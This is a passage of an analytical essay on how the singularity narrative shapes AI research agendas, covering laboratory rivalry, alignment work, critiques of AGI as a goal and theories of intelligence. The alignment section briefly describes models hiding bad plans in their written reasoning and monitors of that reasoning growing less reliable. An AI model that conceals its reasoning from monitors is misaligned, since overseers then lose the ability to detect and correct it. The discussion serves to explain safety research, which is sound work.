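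Rivalry is the harder alternative explanation to rule out, because Pachocki himself cited it. He wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it believes this is the only way to remain at the frontier. He added that he doesn't necessarily think the field should collectively accelerate the research greatly. Each company may therefore pursue a goal that its own chief scientist would prefer everyone to approach more slowly.

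How much a company fears coming second depends on how it expects capability to grow. Suppose one laboratory starts six months before another. If both gain 10 points of capability every half-year, the leader stays 10 points ahead, and being late is a nuisance. If capability doubles every half-year instead, a lead of 20 points to 10 becomes 320 to 160 after two years. The second laboratory is still only six months behind, but the gap in capability has grown sixteenfold. Ordinary competition is enough to make firms race, but a belief in compounding explains why they would race towards this goal in particular, and at such expense. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, made the general point that believing in a transformation creates pressure to reach it first, and traced the argument to Vinge's 1993 paper.

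Signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement of July 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Willison, a programmer who follows the industry closely, counted 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies among them. The signatories included Pachocki, Amodei, Jack Clark and Ilya Sutskever. Another, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", as quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Profit is a strained explanation for more than a thousand employees asking for a way to slow their own projects, though it may apply to a few executives. The investor Marc Andreessen had argued in 2023 that company heads who warn of AI's dangers stand to profit from regulation that keeps newcomers out.

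A choice against commercial interest that only the singularity narrative explains would settle whether the narrative sets research goals. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, comes closest to making one. It promises "one goal and one product" and nothing to sell along the way, the approach Tallinn had defended to Karnofsky in 2011. But its founders lose little money by forgoing a product when investors will value the company at $4.65 billion without one. In that case the narrative still affects the outcome, but through the investors.

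### Alignment research

The narrative's other large research programme is *alignment*, the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend and according to values people would endorse. It grew out of Yudkowsky's 2001 question of how to build a friendly AI. Pachocki now calls alignment the core problem in AI research.

He divided the work into *goal alignment* and *value alignment*. Goal alignment concerns whether an AI tries to accomplish the task it has received. Value alignment concerns whether it follows broad principles when its instructions conflict, when the situation is unfamiliar, or when nobody is watching. Developers mostly use two methods to train for both. The first rewards a model for behaviour that fits a written specification, which works well on average but depends on the training having covered the right situations. The second uses training texts written to encourage a well-behaved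 character, which later training on very hard objectives may distort.

Since neither method is dependable, researchers also try to monitor models. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a monitor can read those steps. If developers never reward or punish the steps, the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad plan in them. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, it hid the steps from users to protect the steps from that training pressure. According to Pachocki, a secondary reason was to prevent competitors from copying the model. Pachocki also reported that monitoring the steps is becoming less reliable as models improve.

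AI safety is a small field for a problem its members consider so important. Stephen McAleese, who tallies staff at AI safety organisations, estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked in it full time, roughly 600 of them on technical questions, up from a total of about 400 in 2022. Such headcounts depend heavily on who qualifies, particularly inside companies, where the same person may work on safety one week and on a product the next. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million in a single call for technical proposals, a large sum for a charity but about a sixteenth of what Recursive Superintelligence raised in one round.

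The singularity idea's influence is clearer in alignment research than in research automation. Ideas from Yudkowsky's institute reached grants and laboratories through Tallinn and Karnofsky. They came years before the money, and in the 2000s no customer was asking for protection from a superintelligence. Part of the work has since gained commercial demand. Training on human feedback, which began as safety research, made the early AI assistants usable, and any firm selling an assistant would now pay for goal alignment. Far fewer customers ask how a system more intelligent than themselves would behave unobserved, so research on that question still owes much more to the singularity narrative.

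The two programmes have also merged. OpenAI wants an automated researcher partly to work on alignment, which is urgent partly because companies are building such researchers. Anthropic has tried the idea on a small scale, giving agents the open problem of how a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% means the strong model does only as well as the weak one, and 100% means it does as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 in computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of production size. The experiment is good evidence that agents can search for solutions to a problem with a clear score, but value alignment doesn't have one yet.

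### Laboratories with other roots

If the narrative sets the agenda, we would expect organisations with little connection to the singularitarians to have chosen different goals. Names are a poor guide to an organisation's goals. In June 2025, Mark Zuckerberg put Meta's AI teams, including its fundamental research laboratory, FAIR, into a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. "Developing superintelligence is coming into sight," he wrote in a memo obtained by Fortune (2025). Two months later, analysts quoted in Fortune (2025) still expected better products that sell more advertisements, which is what Meta's investors had always wanted.

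Microsoft's deal with OpenAI barred it from pursuing AGI research of its own and even capped the size of the models it could train, as Fortune (2025) reported. A disputed idea about the future had become a contractual limit on what one of the world's largest companies could study. Few examples of the narrative's influence are as direct or had as definite an effect. Once the terms changed, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI business, formed a superintelligence team in November 2025. But in Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* he described systems that "tend towards the domain specific", with limits on their autonomy, which do not fit Good's idea of an ultraintelligent machine.

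Dean's announcement for Discovery Loop, by contrast, never mentions superintelligence or an intelligence explosion, only faster science and engineering, yet the company runs automated improvement loops all day. This is the best evidence that engineers can come to automate research for ordinary reasons. Some rival agendas still attract investors. Sifted's Freya Pratty lists AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun founded to build "world models", systems that learn how their surroundings behave, and David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence, which concentrates on learning by trial and error. But the singularity narrative has probably made experienced people harder for such companies to hire. Recursive Superintelligence alone took co-founders from FAIR and DeepMind.

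Chinese laboratories developed far from the Bay Area's email lists and summits. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek with money from his hedge fund, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's destination was AGI. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described a path to superintelligence whose last stage is AI that improves itself. So a company could adopt the goal without Thiel's money or Tallinn's worries. But Chinese researchers read the same papers and compete on the same benchmarks as Californian ones, so this doesn't show that the goal follows from the technology alone. American limits on chip exports also gave DeepSeek a strong reason to study efficiency, whatever it believed about the future.

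In contrast to the companies' goals, the Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mainly about using AI. It aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027. The government would have less reason to plan around adoption rates if it expected an intelligence explosion within a few years.

### Six traps

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) objected to steering a field by one distant goal. Their paper *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, presented at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, describes six traps that they believe talk of AGI makes worse.

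1. *Illusion of consensus.* People share a word and assume that they share a goal. "Superintelligence" already works this way, covering Meta's personal assistant, Microsoft's specialised systems and Sutskever's single product.
2. *Supercharging bad science.* Vague aims produce claims that no experiment could refute. The authors' example is a study whose writers took a model's ability to link objects with their visual context as evidence of "imagination", without asking whether it resembles the human faculty. They also complain that researchers present exploratory work as if it had tested a hypothesis fixed in advance.
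3. *Presuming value-neutrality.* Researchers treat a choice about what is worth having as a technical matter. The authors cite the definition of "universal intelligence" by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, because any account of intelligence favours some abilities over others.
4. *Goal lottery.* Luck or incentives select a goal that has no good justification. For decades researchers neglected deep learning, the method behind today's AI, while industry went all in on hand-written expert systems. Much of deep learning's later success depended on chips that happened to suit it.
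5. *Generality debt.* Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. Engineers normally test a product under standard operating conditions, and a system that its makers advertise for every environment has none.
6. *Normalised exclusion.* The people whom the technology will affect, and experts from other disciplines, have no say in its goals. The authors cite reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to count AGI as achieved only once OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Nobody outside the two companies took part in choosing that measure.

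They recommend that researchers state their goals much more specifically. They also recommend that the field pursue many goals by many methods, for example by spreading computing power more evenly among them, and that more communities and disciplines help choose the goals.

The traps are real, but most are older than the present enthusiasm for AGI, as the paper acknowledges. It claims that AGI aggravates them, but it supports this with examples and no comparison. Someone could test the claim by checking whether papers that invoke AGI have vaguer hypotheses or weaker experiments than papers that don't. Until then, the charge that AGI worsens bad science is plausible but unproven. The case about exclusion is stronger, because research that depends on enormous computers leaves the choice of goals to those who own them.

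The paper's fallback proposal is also weaker than the rest of the paper. If the field must have one overarching goal, the paper suggests supporting and benefiting human beings. That goal is no more specific than AGI, and every company in this section would readily endorse it.

### What a distant goal is good for

Defenders of AGI as a goal can point out that Moore's law coordinated the chip industry, and argue that a field with a hundred separate aims may lack the scale to achieve any of them. OpenAI's experience in 2026 partly supports this. The company set a goal eleven months ahead, organised its research around it and announced success on schedule. But the goal it met was "well-defined research tasks under human direction", which is much closer to what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend than to AGI. Coordination also has a drawback. The *Pacing the Frontier* signatories work in companies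 that a common goal has made very good at moving in one direction, and they have no agreed way to slow down together.

A stronger defence is that aiming at generality was the right engineering choice, because general systems have beaten many specialised ones. The results of 2026 strongly support this. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) lists a computer-checked solution to one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems, thousands of newly discovered software vulnerabilities, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician at Anthropic found with Claude, a general-purpose model. Spreading resources evenly among specialised methods in 2020 might well have delayed all this. Yet specialised work has also succeeded. DeepMind, whose declared aim was AGI, built AlphaFold solely to predict protein structures. The broad goal evidently left room for narrow projects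 there, though by Pachocki's account it left less at OpenAI in 2026.

A term can be useful without an agreed definition. Doctors pursue health and judges pursue fairness, even though philosophers still argue about what those words mean. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that contested ideas can be valuable when people are open about the disagreement. They also concede that a proposal by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind to divide AGI into levels, as engineers do with self-driving cars, deals with some of their complaints. They still reject it because they think a single unifying vision conflicts with pluralism, and that the words "general" and "intelligence" attract hype however carefully anyone defines them.

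A loose term becomes a problem when money or legal rights depend on it. Legg worked for years under the heading of AGI without harm, but Microsoft could not train a larger model until the parties had renegotiated. Companies may be learning this. When OpenAI published its September papers, Willison (2026) remarked of recursive self-improvement, "I think it's their new AGI". The newer term at least refers to a process that people can observe, since they can check whether an AI did a given piece of research.

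### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offered a different expectation in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Their "normal" technologies include electricity and the internet, which transformed society while people remained in control of the pace. They distinguish three stages: the invention of new AI methods, the development of useful products, and the slow change in how people and institutions work. The last stage took decades for electricity because factories had to be redesigned around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same for AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous and organisations have good reason to be careful.

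Anyone who holds this expectation would fund different research. They would put less weight on building an automated AI researcher and more on making systems reliable in a particular hospital or court. Safety work would shift from the values of a hypothetical superintelligence to audits, fallback procedures and ways for people to supervise machines at work. Narayanan and Kapoor also want society to become resilient enough to absorb accidents and misuse that nobody predicted.

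Events in computer security fit the normal-technology view of AI surprisingly well. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software within weeks, and the company then observed that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to patching them. A laboratory guided by the singularity narrative would build a model that is better at finding flaws. On the normal-technology view, what is scarce now is the capacity of thousands of organisations to install patches, and hardly any of the year's very large investments went to that.

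Sceptics in general have done less well at predicting capabilities. Williams notes that in 2022 a group of forecasters with proven records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025. He sympathises with responsible sceptics, among whom he counts Narayanan, but thinks their best arguments concern only how fast and how far AI will advance, not its direction.

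AI companies have already adopted AI faster than the comparison with electricity would suggest. At Anthropic, Claude's share of merged code rose from the low single digits to over 80% in about fifteen months. AI companies have few regulators to satisfy, staff who like new tools, and work that a computer can often check. They are also the only organisations that have to change quickly for a software feedback loop to start. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right that nearly all hospitals, schools and factories will adopt AI slowly, but wrong about AI companies.

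## What picture of human intelligence does the argument assume?

When Good wrote that machines would leave human intelligence "far behind", he supposed that people and machines can have more or less of the same thing. The argument for an intelligence explosion, as Good, Kurzweil and Bostrom gave it, relies on four assumptions about what that thing is:

1. Intelligence is a single quantity, so anyone who could measure it could rank any two minds.
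2. Humans occupy a short stretch of the scale, so a machine that reaches the level of an average person will soon pass the best.
3. Intelligence is separable from the body and from society, so a computer in a data centre could have all of it.
4. Intelligence is the main source of power and progress.

None of the three writers held all four assumptions in a crude form, and Good described human thought in far more detail than most people who quote him do.

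### One quantity

Erler and Müller (2025) observed in *AI as IA* that writers typically explain superintelligence as human general intelligence plus "more of the same". In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad describes the view he attacks as the claim that machines will quickly become "orders of magnitude more intelligent" than the average person. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the claim makes sense only if one mind can have ten times as much intelligence as another. An IQ score gives only a person's position relative to other people, with the average set at 100, so someone who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone who scores 70.

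Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity, because a machine that surpasses every person at every intellectual activity is ahead however the activities are weighted. But Good did use a single quantity when he discussed what the machine would be worth. He took an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and valued an ultraintelligent machine at a million times as much, which he called a "megakeynes". He added that he was uncertain whether the value would be positive or negative.

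Kurzweil measured intelligence in calculations per second. Bostrom was more guarded in his short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), which defines intelligence as a "panoply of cognitive capacities" that includes creativity, social intuition and wisdom. But his later book of the same title treats intelligence as a single variable in differential equations. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014) that Bostrom's argument depends heavily on this simplification. Without it, Davis thought, there is much less reason to expect AI to move quickly from human to superhuman intelligence.

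### A short stretch of the scale

Yudkowsky drew the scale of intelligence as a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, an average person and Einstein on it, the last two almost touching. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) gives the reasoning, which is that the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee is immense compared with the trivial gap between an average person and Einstein, whether measured by number of neurons, differences in brain structure or the evolutionary work involved. In this picture, AI takes a long time to reach the level of an average person and then overtakes Einstein almost at once.

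Good made the same assumption in terms of money. B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, because people can make human brains more easily by having children. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that "at double the cost" the machine could be ultraintelligent. He did not explain this figure. Bostrom pictured all human minds as a "small and fairly tight cluster" in the space of possible minds.

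Two minds can have nearly the same design and still perform very differently. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* points out that breaking one random part often makes a machine worse, but this doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or would be easy to improve. People differ widely where performance can be measured fairly objectively. A 1957 study found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of entrants scored zero and someone scored 100.

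AI Impacts also looked at how long machines took to cross the human range in particular games:

| Game | Progress | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | From a rating of 1300 to 2800, the level of a world champion | About 40 years |
| Go | Most of the range from beginner to top professional | About 25 years |
| Checkers | From challenging a respectable amateur to beating the second-highest-rated player ever | About 40 years |
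| Jeopardy! | From the lower end of champion level to beating the champion | 2 or 3 years |

These figures count against the short stretch, but they come from games, and AI Impacts warned that a machine improving itself might go much faster. Recent progress in mathematics has been closer to Yudkowsky's drawing than chess was. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Williams reported that by the end of November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, unsolved since 1859, with Claude. AI therefore took less than a year and a half to get from the level of the best teenagers to helping with a result that no professional had managed. The width of the human range seems to depend on the task and on how people build the machine, so a single line with Einstein at a fixed point is probably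 the wrong way to draw it.

### Counting the brain's calculations

If intelligence is a quantity, a brain must contain some amount of it. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his book, put the brain at 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second, which he thought enough to reproduce what each region does. Simulating the neurons and their connections in detail would take more:

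10<sup>11</sup> neurons × 10<sup>3</sup> connections each × 10<sup>2</sup> transactions per second × 10<sup>3</sup> calculations per transaction = 10<sup>19</sup> calculations per second

Kurzweil puts the capacity of the whole human race at 10<sup>26</sup> calculations per second, which is ten billion brains at the lower figure. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs how he got from there to a singularity in 2045. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10<sup>17</sup> calculations per second. The world would spend $10<sup>12</sup> a year on computing, or a billion times $1,000, so each year's new computers would match all living human brains. By the mid-2040s (the appendix says about 2049), $1,000 alone would buy the equivalent of the human race, and each year's new computers would have a billion times that capacity.

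A large error in the estimate of the brain's computing power changes the predicted date only a little. If a machine needs 10<sup>19</sup> calculations per second instead of 10<sup>16</sup>, computers must become a thousand times faster, which takes about ten doublings. Kurzweil thought computing power was doubling every year, so the error would delay the date by about ten years. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle, in *Brain limits*, also estimated roughly 10<sup>16</sup> by multiplying 10<sup>15</sup> synapses by ten impulses per second. But Dettmers (2015) compared the brain's processing step by step with that of an artificial neural network, and concluded from his own estimate that a singularity this century was unlikely.

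The larger problem is that a count of calculations may indicate what hardware a mind needs, but it leaves out whatever makes one mind better than another on the same hardware. Merkle's method gives much the same answer for Einstein as for anyone else with a healthy brain. Davis argued more generally that processing speed and brain size do not seem particularly related to differences in intelligence between people.

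### Good's theory of memory and meaning

Good was more interested in what the hardware would have to do. He wrote that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require people to understand more about "the human brain or human thought or both", and he spent most of his paper on that subject.

Good started from the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that a concept is a *cell assembly*, a large group of neurons that fire together. He added *subassemblies*, smaller groups that different assemblies share. In his theory, when an assembly stops firing, some of its subassemblies stay active for up to about ten seconds. They slightly excite the other assemblies they belong to, and at most one of these fires next. People are conscious only of the assembly that is firing, so when this hidden activity produces a new idea, it feels like a flash of inspiration.

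The meaning of a statement, on this theory, is the set of subassemblies it leaves active, and therefore its effect on what the listener thinks next. Good proposed a measure. For every thought *A* that might come next, with the listener's earlier thoughts and frame of mind held fixed, take

log [ P(*A*, if told the statement is true) / P(*A*, if told it is false) ]

Suppose a driver who hears that a bridge is closed has a 50% chance of thinking next about another route, compared with 1% for a driver who hears that it is open. The ratio is 50, so that thought is a large part of what "the bridge is closed" means to the driver. Good offered the whole collection of such ratios as a first approximation to meaning.

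Good thought meaning exists to save space. If people can word each idea in 100 ways, they can word a pair of ideas in 100 × 100 ways. A brain that linked wordings would need 10,000 links where a single link between the ideas would do. A machine would have to save space in the same way, so its builders could not ignore semantics. But Good did not think they had to solve semantics first, because a large artificial neural network might learn meanings through reward and punishment, much as a child does.

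I. J. Good considered it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. He was wrong about the date, though largely right to expect that it would use a neural network. His opening claim, that designing the machine would require a better understanding of the human brain or human thought, now looks weaker, because engineers built today's language models without first working out how people remember or understand.

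### Apart from the body, and above everything else

Good did not fully separate intelligence from the body or from other people. He expected the machine to need a human instructor, and thought its education would be easier if it were "somewhat of a robot", because a robot's activities are concrete. Bostrom makes a much sharper separation in his account of *whole brain emulation*, in which technicians slice and scan a brain, map its connections and run the result on a computer. Kurzweil also expected engineers to reverse-engineer the brain and run its methods on faster machines.

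On the fourth assumption, Bostrom wrote that human brain power is arguably "the chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilisation. Kurzweil turned a similar thought into two equations. *V* is the speed of computation that a given sum buys, *W* is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> are constants:

*V* = *c*<sub>1</sub>*W*  and  d*W*/d*t* = *c*<sub>2</sub>*V*

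Better knowledge leads to faster computers, and faster computers add knowledge more quickly, so both grow exponentially. A second version includes rising spending, which makes growth faster still. Neither version includes delays for experiments, factories or permits.

Davis doubted that power follows intelligence so closely. Apes have much larger brains than mice, he noted, but nothing like human power. Bostrom expects the gap between a superintelligence and people to be like the gap between people and mice, but Davis asked what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. He also argued that a faster machine only saves time, since a slower one can do the same things if its owner is willing to wait.

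MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply from the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, answers that saving time is the whole point. A mind a million times faster than a human one would get through about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 250,000 years in three months. MIRI concedes in a note that if a discovery requires a new particle accelerator, building it may take longer than the thinking. The same limit applies to much of AI research, because a training run takes as long as the chips need, however quickly the researcher thinks.

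### Where the single scale came from

Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, argued that people have mostly used the concept of intelligence to justify who rules. Aristotle claimed that reason marks some people out as masters from birth and that those who lack it are natural slaves. For most of the next two thousand years, Europeans gave more weight to piety and inherited right. Aristotle's argument became useful again when European powers needed to justify conquering and enslaving other peoples. Scientists then looked for numbers to support the ranking, at first by measuring skulls, but this effort had collapsed by the middle of the nineteenth century.

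The English scientist Francis Galton made the first systematic attempt to measure mental ability directly. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869) he set out to show that ability is inherited and determines success in life. He invented the word "eugenics" and believed that the poor were poor because they were intellectually inferior, and that they should be discouraged from having children.

In 1905, the French psychologist Alfred Binet designed the first test that resembles a modern IQ test. He meant it to find children so far behind that they needed special education, not to rank everyone else. A group of American psychologists active in the eugenics movement turned it into a way to rank people. One of them, Lewis Terman of Stanford, published an expanded version in 1916, the Stanford-Binet, and predicted that testing would reveal "enormously significant racial differences in general intelligence".

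During the First World War the group tested 1.75 million US Army recruits. Carl Brigham of Princeton used the results in a 1923 book that ranked the "Nordic" race highest in intelligence and Black Americans lowest. According to Cave, Brigham's work contributed to racial segregation and to immigration laws that kept out many European Jews just as Nazism was rising. After the laws were in force, Brigham admitted that his analysis of inherited racial difference was baseless.

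Cave says he takes no position on the "complex and contested science of general intelligence", and that some people's use of the concept does not discredit the whole study of mental tests. He is right to limit his argument this way. Brigham's conclusions were wrong because his analysis was wrong, and a test with a disgraceful past might still measure something. Terman and Brigham wanted a ranking of races, which the questions in Binet's test did not produce on their own.

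Cave suggested five ways in which this history still affects debates about AI. First, people treat intelligence as the root of everything good. Stephen Hawking and three other scientists did so in 2014 when they wrote that all civilisation has to offer is "a product of human intelligence", though even Galton had counted zeal and hard work alongside ability. Second, the worship of brilliance may keep people out of the technology industry. Cave cited a 2015 study which found that academic disciplines that prize raw brilliance have fewer women and African Americans. Third, the old link between intelligence and the mastery of nature encourages people to expect AI to fix the climate and to put off changing how much they consume.

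The last two concern fear. Cave argued that the public worries more about lawyers losing their jobs to AI than about the poorer people whom automated systems are more likely to harm, because the professional classes have long regarded intelligence as what sets them apart. He also argued that men whose privileges rested on a claim to superior intelligence have the most to lose from something more intelligent, which may be why affluent white men have been so prominent in warning about it.

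Cave offered all five as lines of enquiry. The second has the best evidence because someone measured the differences between disciplines, although such a correlation could have several causes. The fifth may explain why certain people fear superintelligence, but it doesn't show whether they are wrong to fear it.

### What the general factor shows

The best scientific support for a single scale is the *general factor*, or *g*. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated, such as vocabulary and rotating shapes in the mind. Psychologists use *g* to summarise these positive correlations. If *g* is all that two tests have in common, the correlation between them is the product of their separate correlations with *g*. For example, two tests that correlate with *g* at 0.8 and 0.6 will correlate with each other at 0.48. *g* accounts for 0.8<sup>2</sup>,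 or 64%, of the variation in people's scores on the first test and 36% on the second.

That makes *g* useful, because one score can help predict many others. It doesn't show that the brain contains one thing called intelligence. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that the same pattern can arise without any general ability. Suppose the mind has 100 unrelated small abilities and every test draws on 50 of them at random. Two tests will share about 25, so their scores will correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5. All the tests will correlate positively, and a psychologist will find a general factor in the results.

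*g* also describes differences between people. In a population of identical geniuses, it would vanish because there would be no differences to correlate. *g* therefore gives little reason to think that a machine's abilities will rise and fall together. MIRI accepts this and sees no obvious reason to expect an equally informative number for artificial minds. It quotes Bostrom, who wrote that nobody would know what an imaginary AI with an IQ of 6,455 could do, since it might just have special tricks for solving intelligence-test questions.

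### Other pictures

The economist Robin Hanson objected to Bostrom that intelligence is a collection of many separate skills. This describes machines better than people, whose skills at least correlate. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could do nothing else. A 2019 report from the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's own centre at Oxford, distinguished the ability to learn from competence at particular tasks, and argued that AI and humans combine the two in radically different ways. An adult who learns quickly usually knows a lot as well, whereas a trained model can be very competent yet learn nothing further while people use it.

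On a second view, intelligence is mainly the skill of a living body dealing with its surroundings. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued for decades that experts act well because they have a body and a feel for the situation that nobody can write down as rules. In a 2006 study, for example, most people could not draw where a bicycle's frame, pedals and chain go, even when they owned a bicycle and rode it often. Their knowledge of cycling was a practical ability to ride. As a general claim about intelligence, this view has become harder to defend over the past year, because AI models without bodies now contribute to research mathematics. It still matters for the kinds of intelligence explosion that depend on chip plants and factories, where somebody or something has to handle the equipment.

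The third alternative places intelligence in culture and institutions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google cites the bicycle study for this view in Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*. He wrote that individual humans are only "smart-ish", since most city-dwellers could not explain how a flush toilet works, let alone invent one, but that humanity as a whole is already superintelligent. A participant in *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group on Bostrom's book, argued that people 20,000 years ago had roughly the same brains as people today but hardly any of their power, so the difference must come from what people have accumulated and passed on since. Another participant replied that these early people had spread across the planet while chimpanzees had not, so the brain evidently made some difference.

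In Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, Kurzweil said that the total computing capacity of human brains is, for practical purposes, fixed. If so, it can't have driven the acceleration he documented.

An intelligence explosion is no less likely if human intelligence is collective, as sceptics often argue. If human power came from sharing knowledge, machines may have the greater advantage, because they can copy knowledge exactly. Bostrom noted that each new copy of an artificial mind could start with everything its predecessors had learned, whereas a child needs twenty years of schooling to learn a small part of what earlier generations knew. Agüera y Arcas describes language models as compressed human collective intelligence. A thousand copies of one model would be more like a research institute than a single genius, and they would not have to be recruited.

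### Does the explosion need a single scale?

Chalmers gave a version of the argument that does not mention intelligence. He argued that people can build systems with greater programming ability than their own, and that those systems can build others with still greater programming ability. If various other reasoning abilities increase with programming ability, they will grow explosively too. MIRI finds this version more plausible than Bostrom's wording, and notes that Bostrom considered the single scale of intelligence inessential.

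The reply answers the objection that the argument fails merely because intelligence has many dimensions. An explosion needs machines that are good at AI research, whether or not they have other abilities, such as painting. Good's returns problem remains, because each gain in programming ability must still produce a large enough next gain.

But AI research itself requires many different skills, and the models of 2026 are much better at some than at others. OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but finish fewer than half of the research tasks that take two to four hours without help. At Anthropic, Claude writes most of the code, while people still choose the problems and judge the results.

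This unevenness limits the speed of the loop. Suppose AI does 80% of the work instantly and people do the remaining 20% at their old pace. Research then goes five times as fast, and making the machines better at their 80% adds nothing. At 95% the limit is twenty times, and there is a limit as long as people do any necessary part of the work. So the argument doesn't need a general scale of intelligence, but a full explosion needs machines that are good enough at every necessary part of AI research, including judging what is worth trying. OpenAI aims to automate that judgement by 2028 with a system that sets its own research questions.

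The argument also moves from skill at programming to skill at everything else. The same general models have improved at code, mathematics and finding security flaws together, as Chalmers's version predicts. But a computer can often check the answers in those fields, so this is weaker evidence that diplomacy or wisdom would improve too. Bostrom suggested a route that does not depend on the abilities being correlated. As *Superintelligence 8* summarises it, an AI with strong research skills might deliberately build the social skills it lacks. It would need some way to tell a good negotiation from a bad one, and much of that evidence comes from how people respond, sometimes years later.

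## How did human ability become the yardstick for machines?

Good's argument depends on the arrival of a machine that can do everything a person can. Anyone who accepts the argument will want to know how close that machine is, which requires a test that compares machines with people. Researchers have been writing such tests for decades, and machines keep passing them. Each time, people have had to question the test's *construct validity*, psychologists' term for the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures.

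### Conversation and chess

The habit of comparing machines with people is older than the singularity narrative. In Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell them apart. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists common objections to this test, including that a machine could in principle pass by looking up its replies in an enormous table, and that an intelligent machine could fail because it adds too quickly or never makes a typing error. In one contest, a person was mistaken for a machine by the judges, one of whom explained that "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare".

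Chess seemed a cleaner test, because playing it well requires a person to be good at learning. But when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, it showed that a machine could play well without being good at learning. Legg and Hutter remarked that if the rules of chess had changed, Kasparov would still have been a formidable player, while Deep Blue would have been useless until its engineers rebuilt it.

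### A measure that leaves people out

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, was a doctoral student when he wrote *Universal Intelligence* with Marcus Hutter. They wanted a definition that would apply to any machine at all. Informally, they took intelligence to be the ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Formally:

Υ(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ* ∈ *E*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> *V*<sub>*μ*</sub><sup>*π*</sup>

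- *π* is the agent, meaning any rule that turns the history so far into a next action.
- *μ* is an environment. It receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- *V*<sub>*μ*</sub><sup>*π*</sup> is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
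- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ(*π*) is the agent's universal intelligence, the sum of all its expected rewards after weighting.

The weight 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> halves with every extra bit, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter chose it to reward the use of Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although a more complicated formula also fits the four numbers and gives 58 next.

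A simplified example with only two environments shows how the sum works. In one, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and always guessing "one" earns half the available reward. The other is chess. Suppose the coin game takes 3 bits to describe and chess takes 8 (real programs would be much longer).

| | Weight | Reward of a chess machine | Reward of a simple learner |
|---|---|---|---|
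| Coin game | 2<sup>−3</sup> = 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Chess | 2<sup>−8</sup> = 1/256 | 1 | 0 |
| Universal intelligence | | 0.0039 | 0.0625 |

The learner's intelligence score is sixteen times the chess machine's, although the learner cannot play chess. Legg and Hutter wanted this result because they regarded Deep Blue as too narrow to count as generally intelligent.

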